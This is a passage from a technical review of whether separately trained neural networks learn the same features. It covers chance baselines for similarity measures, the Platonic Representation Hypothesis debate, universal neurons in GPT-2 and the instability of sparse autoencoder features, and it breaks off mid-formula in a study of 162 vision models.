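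| Strong up to rotation (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*) | One rotation per layer lines up all the features | After rotation, matched features activate on the same new inputs | Features that still differ after the best rotation | The best rotation onto noise with the same covariances |
| Shared core (Bereska and Gavves) | Features that meet a stated test for "core" recur in every model | All core features recur in new models | A core feature that is missing from a similarly trained model | How often non-core features recur |
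| Weak, common family (Chughtai and colleagues) | Each model uses some members of a fixed list | New models stay within the list, even if they use different members | A model that solves the task with something off the list | How often an arbitrary solution would fit the list |
| Weak, common algorithm (Barez and colleagues) | Models go through the same steps using different features | Changing a step has the predicted effect in every model | Equally accurate models that go through different steps | How well the description fits a model built to work another way |
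| Separate axes (*What, Where, and How*) | Models agree on which concepts get specific neurons, but not on where or how | Further models show the same split | A further model with an unrelated ranking of concepts | The ranking agreement after shuffling the concepts' names |

The strong version is the easiest to refute because it covers all models, so one clear exception is enough. A practical test has to allow for measurement error, since an imperfect sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that is there. The weak versions are compatible with many more outcomes, which has raised doubts about whether they rule anything out.

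### Can the weak version fail?

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks and finds three features in each, with none shared between networks. The researcher could say that all ten draw on one family of thirty features, but a claim like this would be true whatever the networks had learned, because the family can grow to fit. If an eleventh network has three new features, the family becomes thirty-three. A claim about "underlying principles" is even harder to refute, because a vague enough principle fits any network that works.

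The objection holds unless researchers fix the family of solutions before looking at the networks and keep it small relative to the number of possible solutions. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally good solutions and the family contains ten of them. If training had no preference among the solutions, the probability that five new networks would all land in the family is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the family contained 900 of the 1,000, the probability would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so that result would be very weak evidence that training favors the family.

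The arithmetic tasks of Chughtai and colleagues come close to this ideal, because the list of possible features is known from mathematics before training starts. One task was to combine two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. In theory, seven basic features can represent these rearrangements, taking up between 1 and 36 dimensions each and 120 in total. Since 120 dimensions are enough to represent any table of numbers about 120 rearrangements, no result could refute the claim that a network uses some mixture of the seven, but finding a network that uses most of them would refute the claim that it uses only a few.

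In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of the features accounted for practically all the variation in the input weights. These two take up 17 of 120 dimensions, so they would have accounted for only about 14% of the variation in an arbitrary table of weights. Even the two largest features on the list would have accounted for only about half, so the prediction could easily have failed. Later work challenged part of the wider account. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues found a different kind of circuit in networks trained in the same way on rearrangements.

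McCracken and colleagues widened a family in their own work. They expected networks that add numbers on a clock face to sort the numbers into exact, evenly spaced groups, then widened the definition to include approximate groups because the networks often used groupings that did not fit. As they acknowledge in their proof, any neuron whose activation follows a sine wave satisfies the wider definition, so finding that such neurons fit it adds no support. But they also claimed that the neurons do follow sine waves and that the number of different frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. These claims could be false, and they checked them on several architectures and many clock sizes. Widening a family is legitimate if the new version makes falsifiable predictions like these about networks that were not used to revise it.

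Researchers need the same discipline when they move to a more abstract level after a failure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* treats the discovery of different circuits for one arithmetic task as an apparent counterexample to universality, then compares the geometry of the networks' representations and concludes that the hypothesis may be true after all. Both findings can be correct, since one concerns circuits and the other geometry. But if researchers respond to every failure by moving to a more abstract level, they will eventually reach one at which all successful networks agree.

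Bereska and Gavves' strong version has a similar weakness. If "core" just means the features that recur, then core features recur by definition. A test would need an independent criterion for "core", such as how much a network's accuracy falls when it loses the feature.

For photographs and ordinary language, no theory supplies a list of the possible features. *What, Where, and How* avoids this problem by using programming languages, whose grammar fixes the constructs in advance. But one of its analyses tests four groups of Rust keywords on the same Qwen neurons whose clustering had suggested them. Reusing the neurons biases the test in the groups' favour, yet one of the four still did no better than chance. For image and language models, researchers could compile the list from one set of networks, keep it fixed, and count how many features of newly trained networks fall outside it.

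## How much agreement would appear by chance?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared image models with language models, and the highest score for any pair was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper left open whether this was strong agreement lowered by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

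They measured neighbour overlap. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ran the images through an image model and the captions through a language model. For each image they found the ten other images with the most similar activations, and they did the same for its caption among the other captions. The score is the average share of the ten neighbours that the two lists have in common. If the two models were unrelated, each neighbour in one list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of appearing in the other, so the expected score is about 0.01. The best pair of models scored about sixteen times that. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), by contrast, two sets of pure noise can score 0.5.

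### Shuffling the inputs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) estimates the chance level by shuffling. For example, if two networks have processed the same 1,000 photographs, the method keeps the first network's activations in order and shuffles the second's, so that the first network's response to a spaniel might be paired with the second's response to a truck. Shuffling removes the correspondence between the networks but leaves each network's set of activations unchanged, including any outliers and clusters. The score computed after shuffling is therefore a sample of what chance produces.

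They repeat this 200 to 500 times and set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

with negative values set to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

This works for any similarity measure with a known maximum, without a separate theory for each, but it assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Ten frames from the same video are not interchangeable, because their representations are similar in any network, so researchers have to shuffle in a way that keeps such groups intact.

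### Wider layers look more alike

The CKA score expected by chance, where CKA is the cosine between two networks' tables of dot products, depends on the number of neurons. Suppose each network has *d* neurons, which produce independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 for each of *n* inputs.

- Each entry on a table's diagonal is the dot product of an activation list with itself, which is about *d*.
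- Each other entry is the dot product of two unrelated lists. It averages 0, and its square averages *d*.
- When the two tables are multiplied entry by entry and summed, the diagonals contribute about *nd*², and everything else cancels on average.
- The sum of squares in each table is about *nd*² from the diagonal and *n*²*d* from the rest.

The cosine is therefore about *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*), which simplifies to *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.5 for 1,000 neurons and 0.89 for 8,000. These scores arise only because every input is similar to itself in both networks. When *d* is much smaller than *n*, the formula is close to *d*/*n*, which is the growth rate that Gröger and colleagues derive.

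Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average CKA over all shuffles. The formula replaces the number of neurons with an effective dimension, which is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. If both layers have an effective dimension of 50, the average shuffled CKA on 1,024 inputs is 50/1,023, or about 0.05, regardless of how many neurons they have. An unbiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonals of the similarity matrices, and its chance level is zero.

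Width also inflates the score of networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two noisy copies of a shared signal. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider. So a study that compares small models with large ones could seem to show similarity growing with model size when it doesn't.

Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. Its chance level for *k* neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on width, and researchers can keep *k* and *n* the same for every model.

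### Searching for the best match

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare all of them and report the highest score. Huh and colleagues did this too. But the highest of many chance scores is above average, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. If there are *M* pairs, with an average chance score of μ and a spread of σ, Gröger and colleagues show that

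expected highest score ≤ μ + *C*σ√(log *M*),

where *C* is a constant no larger than 3. The increase is slow. Going from 4 pairs of layers to 16,384 multiplies the last term by only about 2.6. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so the number of truly separate comparisons is smaller than *M*. Still, when Gröger and colleagues built models out of pure noise, the highest CKA rose steadily as they went from 2 layers to 128.

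The solution was to apply the same shuffle of the inputs to every layer, search all the pairs of layers again, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not fix the problem. In general, the baseline has to go through every selection step that the real data went through.

The same problem affects searches for matching neurons. The correlation between two unrelated neurons on *n* independent inputs has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, or 0.032 for 1,000 inputs. If a researcher searches 4,096 unrelated neurons for the best match, the expected maximum correlation is at most √(2 ln 4,096) ≈ 4.1 times this, or 0.13. For 100 inputs, the limit is 0.41. Typical values are slightly lower, about 0.12 for 1,000 inputs and 0.36 for 100. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 for AlexNet neurons is well above these values,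 so this kind of chance correlation is unlikely to explain their matches.

However, these numbers assume bell-shaped activations, and features that are rarely active can match by chance much more easily. As an extreme case, suppose every feature is active on one of 1,000 inputs. Two features active on the same input then have a correlation of 1. Among 4,096 unrelated features, the probability that at least one matches a given feature perfectly is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 98%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce features that are inactive on most inputs, so the formula for bell-shaped activations is unreliable for them. Shuffling and repeating the search is safer, because shuffling doesn't change how often each feature is active.

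### Recalculating the Platonic result

Huh and colleagues used their scores to argue for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This claim is about whole layers, not individual features or circuits. Their main evidence was that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of image models. They attributed this to larger models, more varied tasks and a bias towards simple solutions.

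Better language models also tend to be wider and deeper, which is exactly what inflates some similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 image models, which makes 204 pairs, using the same kind of Wikipedia data. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

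| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures, which are global in that they use the relations between all pairs of inputs, lost most of their trend, but neighbour overlap kept its trend. (The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.) Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since two models that agreed on everything would also agree on neighbours.

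All 204 pairs still beat chance on both the global and the local measures, but the evidence that global similarity grows as models improve mostly disappeared. One variant of CKA, set to be sensitive only to the exact distances between very close inputs, gave raw scores near 1, but for most pairs these were no higher than shuffled data would give.

Two papers from late 2026 dispute the contrast between local and global. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this contrast mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local, but it also ignores distances and records only which inputs are linked. They therefore used a global measure that ignores distances too. For each model, they joined all the inputs into one tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted how many links the trees of two models shared. After calibration,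 all 204 pairs scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with model size.

When they also required shared links to have similar lengths, the scores fell and the trend flattened. Their strict settings tolerated very little mismatch. In one, a 1% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 37%, and the scores dropped to about 6% of their original values. The drop is therefore unsurprising, and the flattening is more informative.

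Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree measure is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but their number showed no established trend with size.

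They also object to the calibration itself. After shuffling, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layers that match best on the real data. For example, if a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and the highest shuffled score, from a different layer, is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or 0.14. If a larger model's best layer scores 0.45 but its highest shuffled score is 0.38, its calibrated score is 0.07/0.62, or 0.11. The larger model gets a lower calibrated score despite its higher raw score, even if the chance level in the best-matching layers is low for both models.

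For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues predicted this drop from each model's activations alone. When they instead compared layers at fixed depths, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Their conclusion that global convergence remains an open question seems right, but it is harder to see how their explanation covers unbiased CKA, which also lost its trend even though its average chance level is zero in every layer.

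*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the trend in neighbour overlap held across 55 language models, including many newer ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the trend, and their overlap with a standard image model levelled off. On two of the language-prediction tests that Huh and colleagues had used, the trend partly continued.

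### Untrained networks, rotations and raw inputs

Shuffling removes every relationship between the two networks, including the one that comes from receiving the same inputs. If two networks agree more than a shuffled baseline, they have something in common, but they may not have learned it. Other baselines remove less, so they rule out more specific explanations.

An untrained network has the same design as the trained one but random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used such networks as a baseline to check a standard test of whether SAE features are interpretable (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of those models. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model explained each feature from examples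 of text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated it.

In many settings the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new set of random numbers every time it appeared, and the explanations were then about as good as guessing. This suggests that the test does detect some structure, but that the structure may not come from training.

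One possible source is the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a weighted sum of two directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where f₁ measures how strongly a certain word is present. A layer that multiplies this by a random matrix W produces f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂). This changes the directions but keeps the strengths, so an SAE could still recover a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues also found hints that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs, and left open which effect matters more.

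Features in the random networks, however, tended to be active on one or a few particular words at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. This experiment concerned interpretability and did not match features between networks, but it suggests a problem for matching. Two untrained language models could each have a feature for the word "the", and a matching method would correctly pair those features. To show that training produced the agreement, researchers need evidence that trained networks match better than untrained ones, preferably on features that involve more than a single word.

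Randomly rotating one network's activations is a good baseline for claims about individual neurons, because rotation mixes the neurons together but preserves the arrangement of the inputs. For example, if two layers of 512 uncorrelated, equally active neurons match perfectly, rotating one layer lowers the best match for a typical neuron from 1 to about 0.14. A similar drop between two real networks would show that individual neurons correspond, and not just the overall arrangement of inputs. If the matches hardly fell, the neurons would be matching little better than random directions do. This baseline is useless for CKA and neighbour overlap, because rotation leaves both unchanged.

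Networks may also agree because the inputs already resemble each other. Two photographs of beaches have similar colours in similar places, and two networks could both place them close together just by preserving that similarity. Gröger and colleagues ran the same inputs through unrelated random networks and found no similarity after calibration, but their inputs were random numbers, which don't resemble each other the way photographs of beaches do. For real data, a researcher can make a similarity table from the pixels and measure how much of the networks' agreement it explains. Suppose each network's table has a correlation of 0.7 with the pixel table, and the networks' tables have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If the networks' tables had only pixel similarity in common, their expected correlation would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so nearly all of the agreement could come from the pixels.

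### Selection effects

A baseline can only correct for choices that it repeats. Several common choices happen outside the calculation.

If researchers discard every pair with a correlation below 0.5 and report that the rest average 0.7, that average mostly reflects the cut-off. The share of all features that have a match is more informative, and Li and colleagues reported this share for AlexNet. Researchers can also test the chosen pairs on new inputs. The best match among 4,096 unrelated neurons may reach a correlation of 0.36 on 100 inputs, but on another 100 inputs the same pair's correlation will be zero on average.

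**Studying only interpretable features.** Common, clear-cut features are the easiest to interpret, and they also tend to recur when researchers retrain an SAE. Suppose a fifth of a network's features are interpretable and 90% of these recur in a second network, while only 20% of the others do. Researchers who studied only the interpretable features would find 90% agreement, but the figure for the whole network is 34%. To avoid this bias, researchers can sample features at random before looking at them and include the ones they cannot explain when calculating agreement.

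**Choosing measures and thresholds afterwards.** Huh and colleagues openly describe how they arrived at their method. CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. Using the activations for a caption's last word gave no strong signal, so they averaged over all the words. They preferred to compare neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Shuffling the inputs corrects for the search over layers but not for the search over methods. If 20 independent versions of an analysis each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%.

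The choice of method probably did not produce this result. Gröger and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between video and language models also rose with model size when the video models were large enough, and You and colleagues found that all 143 of their video and language pairs scored above chance. The result may still hold only for this kind of measure.

If ten groups look for a known circuit in new models and only the three that find it publish, readers will see three successes out of three. No calculation within a single paper can correct for this. Researchers can reduce the problem by listing their models and predictions in advance and reporting every outcome. Shi and colleagues registered some of their tests beforehand, and report that several predictions from their theory failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

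### Matching the baseline to the claim

The right baseline removes the property the claim is about and keeps everything else the same. The last column of the table lists other explanations that would remain even if the real networks agree more than the baseline does.

| Claim | Suitable baseline | What could still explain the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers arrange inputs in related ways | Shuffled inputs, with any search over layers repeated | Similarities already present in the inputs |
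| The networks add something to the inputs | Similarity of the raw pixels or words | The design of the networks |
| Training produced the agreement | Untrained networks of the same design | Shared training data |
| Individual neurons correspond | A random rotation of one layer | Neurons that respond to different things that usually occur together |
| Similarity grows as models improve | Shuffled scores for every model, at layers fixed in advance | A choice of measure or inputs that favours the trend |

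A comparison also needs a ceiling, the score the method gives when agreement is as high as possible. For SAEs this ceiling can be low. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of them. If SAEs from two different models shared 25%, their agreement would therefore be close to the ceiling.

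### Why beating chance is not enough

With enough inputs, almost any relationship is stronger than chance would produce. On a million independent inputs, a correlation of 0.005 is five times the spread expected by chance, so it would be statistically significant but too weak to matter in practice.

Koepke and colleagues also found, in the Platonic comparison, that overlap can be far above chance and still be small. They kept the 1,024 original images and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one image model and one language model, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. The lower score is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million, but it means the two models share less than 1% of their neighbours.

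The likely reason is that in a small collection, both models may choose the same nearest neighbour only because nothing else fits better. In a large one, an image model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both are sensible matches. When Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew, so the models share broad categories. This also casts doubt on the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already about 1% of the collection.

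Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to this change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so fine-grained agreement is possible even though the image and language models lacked it.

Individual features can differ in the same way, like the fur and dog-body detectors that worried Olah and colleagues. Suppose one network has a train feature, active on 50 of 1,000 photographs, and another has a railway-track feature, active on those 50 and on 50 more. Their correlation is 0.69, more than twenty times the spread expected by chance. Shuffled inputs, untrained networks and random rotations would probably all give much lower correlations, yet half of the photographs that activate the track feature contain no train.

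## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Any features that separately trained networks share should be easiest to see in language models that differ only in their random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for matching neurons across such replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, using five seeds for each size.

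"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five separately trained models by running 100 million tokens (words and pieces of words) through each. For every neuron in the first model, it found the most highly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. As a baseline, it repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with random weights, roughly a random rotation. It called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

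By this test, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model were universal, or 1.3%. The share was the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The threshold is high, since a neuron with a baseline of 0.3 needs an average correlation above 0.8, whereas the 2015 AlexNet study counted correlations of 0.5 or more as matches. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold, so the exact percentage matters less than how few neurons come close to a one-to-one match.

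In the weak version of the hypothesis, each model picks somewhat arbitrarily from a common family of features. A neuron in the first model would then often have a close match in one or two of the others and none in the rest. There was little sign of this, since the gap between a neuron's best and worst match across the four models averaged only 0.05, or about 0.1 for universal neurons. At the level of neurons, the models seem to share a small core, and the rest is peculiar to each model, unless the family is so large that two models rarely pick the same member.

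### What the universal neurons do

Most universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one particular word or word fragment, usually in the first two layers. Some of these are alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that start with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have one. Other universal neurons respond to whatever follows a comma, to the position of a word in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. There are fewer distinct shared features than universal neurons because many of the neurons are near-duplicates. For example, 105 neurons respond to the marker that begins a text.

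In the later layers, almost all universal neurons have a clear effect on the model's prediction. Some raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower it. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through, but neurons that lower them outnumber them just before the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights show largely the same pattern. This agreement is looser because it concerns the number of neurons of each kind at each depth, but it holds across model sizes and families.

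One late neuron in the medium-sized GPT-2 has very large weights but hardly changes the score of any word directly. It acts through the last step before the model computes probabilities, which rescales the activations to a standard size. The neuron adds a large amount in a direction that favours no particular word, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and the probabilities become more even. When Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron to higher values, the model became less certain, while the rank of the correct next word barely changed. They found a neuron with the same role in the small GPT-2. This is causal evidence about what the neurons do, but it comes from one model of each size.

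Universal neurons are inactive on most inputs and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning. The activations of the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as they would if each neuron mixed many features. The low percentage of universal neurons is strong evidence against the strictest version of universality, in which networks are identical once their neurons are reordered. It is much weaker evidence about whether networks learn the same features, since two networks could have all the same features and spread them over their neurons differently.

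### Comparing dictionaries from different models

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare features that do not have their own neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs from pairs of related models, such as Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The directions of features in these two models cannot be compared directly, because one has 2,304 dimensions per layer and the other has 3,584. The researchers hypothesized that features have similar positions relative to each other, so that if the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they are close together in the other.

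The comparison had three steps:

1. They ran the same texts through both models and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most.
2. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose strongest activations had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner.
3. They took the directions of the remaining features and measured how similarly the two models arranged them.

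They used two measures for the third step. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the main directions in which each set of features varies, then finds the weighted combinations of these that correlate most strongly between the models. Representational similarity analysis tabulates the distances between features in each model and checks whether the distances fall in the same order in both tables. As a baseline, they applied both measures to the same features paired at random.

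For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The correlation between their distance tables was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. SVCCA is a looser measure because it allows each space to be stretched and skewed before the comparison. So the two models arrange their features in related ways, but two features that are close together in one model may well be further apart in the other.

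This test avoids circularity because it pairs features by their activations and scores them by their directions. Its main weakness is the filtering, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. Lan and colleagues say that discarding the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably, and suggest that those pairs were bad matches. Some may have been, but both models presumably need features for punctuation. The score of 0.70 describes a selected minority of features and is not an estimate of how many features the models share.

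The text samples were also small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature active on one token in a thousand would be active on only about 22 tokens, which makes its correlations unreliable.

Features for related concepts often had similar arrangements too. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings of the same features. In two Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. The random scores are higher here than for whole layers because the groups are small.

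A revised version of the study includes a control with an untrained network. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights except in the first step, which turns tokens into activations. The two sets of features had very low similarity, and only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filters. This counts against the idea that the text alone makes any two networks arrange their features the same way.

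However, these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, while those used for the main Pythia results were trained on about 8 billion. In experiments with SAEs trained this briefly, only 2% to 4% of pairs remained on average, so part of the low result may come from poor SAEs. The control also compares a trained network with an untrained one, and two untrained networks might resemble each other more.

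Lan and colleagues describe the shared features as "weakly universal" and stress that a notable fraction of features are specific to one SAE. That seems fair, but they compared only models with the same tokenizer (the rule for dividing text into tokens), mostly from the same family. Similar training data could explain much of the agreement.

### When two SAEs disagree about one network

The unmatched features are hard to interpret because SAEs disagree even when the network is the same. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, though their definition of "shared" was strict. Each SAE feature has two directions, one that determines when it activates and one that it contributes to the reconstruction. They matched the features one-to-one twice, once by each direction, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner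 both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching. By this definition, smaller SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, making nine. If each SAE drew its features at random from one large pool, a feature would have a 58% chance of being absent from each of the other eight, and about 0.58⁸, or 1%, of features would be absent from all eight. The real figure was about 35%. So features differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, and training a few more SAEs still leaves many features that appear in only one.

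The features that failed to recur were less interpretable on average, but some were very clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two features was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the network had no feature for country names in these citations.

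SAEs can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed, and they think an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this. Lan and colleagues used SAEs from the same collection to compare Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. The shared seed is less likely to have created false matches there because the two models have different numbers of dimensions, but neither paper tested for this.

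### Unstable features in a stable region

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that do not recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs, using a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

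Removing random sets of stable features from the reconstruction damaged it and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing sets of unstable features four times as large. The researchers made the unstable sets larger to allow for those features' lower activity. The unstable features tended to be about the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable features.

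The unstable features changed from run to run but lay in the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE and found that these accounted for the unstable features of another SAE almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Their explanation is that a region with few dimensions can be divided into features in many equally good ways. A point on a map one kilometre east and one kilometre north of the origin can be described with two features, "east" and "north", or with a single feature, "north-east", at a strength of about 1.41. If the data vary enough in every direction, neither description is better, and the SAE's random starting weights may determine which one it learns.

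They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly from every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, and a random region of that size would capture about 60% of any direction by chance. The evidence for a shared region therefore depends on how closely the results from different SAEs agree, not on high coverage alone.

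The question of whether two networks share these features may have no definite answer. If one network's features can be divided up in several equally good ways, there is no fixed list to compare with another network's. The strong version of the hypothesis would then have to be a claim about regions, and individual features would be one convenient way to describe them.

Feature stability also helps distinguish trained networks from those with random weights, which automatic interpretability scores failed to do in the work of Heap and colleagues. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though automatic explanations could still score well. Recurrence across SAEs is therefore a useful first filter before comparing features between networks.

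### How the choice of SAE changes the answer

The share of features that recur depends heavily on the SAE's design. Many recent SAEs, including the 96 trained on GPT-2, keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues compared these with an older type that penalises the total activation. At a similar number of active features, 81% of the older type's features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. However, the older type reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately, accounting for 83% of their variation instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the older type, and less overlap with larger dictionaries.

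The amount of training also affects how many features match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. With 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, one recent type of SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found features that another SAE would find.

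Even these figures may be too high. In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. SAEs trained from independent seeds would probably have fewer features in common.

| Study | Model | What differed between the SAEs | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
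| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues (recent type) | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million or 500 million activations | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues (older type) | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million or 500 million activations | 47% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the SAEs differ in size and Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule that compares only one of each feature's two directions. But each row compares SAEs trained on the same network, so all the disagreement comes from the SAEs.

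These figures are the upper limit for a comparison between networks that uses the same kind of SAE. To get around this limit, researchers could train several SAEs on each network, keep the features that recur in nearly all of them, and count how many have a counterpart in the other network. The result would apply only to the part of each network that SAEs can describe reliably.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

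Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided SAEs and compared many more networks. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, to 162 vision models and recorded the activations in each model's second-to-last layer. For each model, they made a table of how similar every pair of photographs was. They then approximated each table with 50 dimensions:

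similarity of photographs *i* and *j* ≈ *w*ᵢ₁*w*ⱼ₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*w*ⱼ₂ + … + *w*ᵢ₅₀*w*ⱼ₅₀

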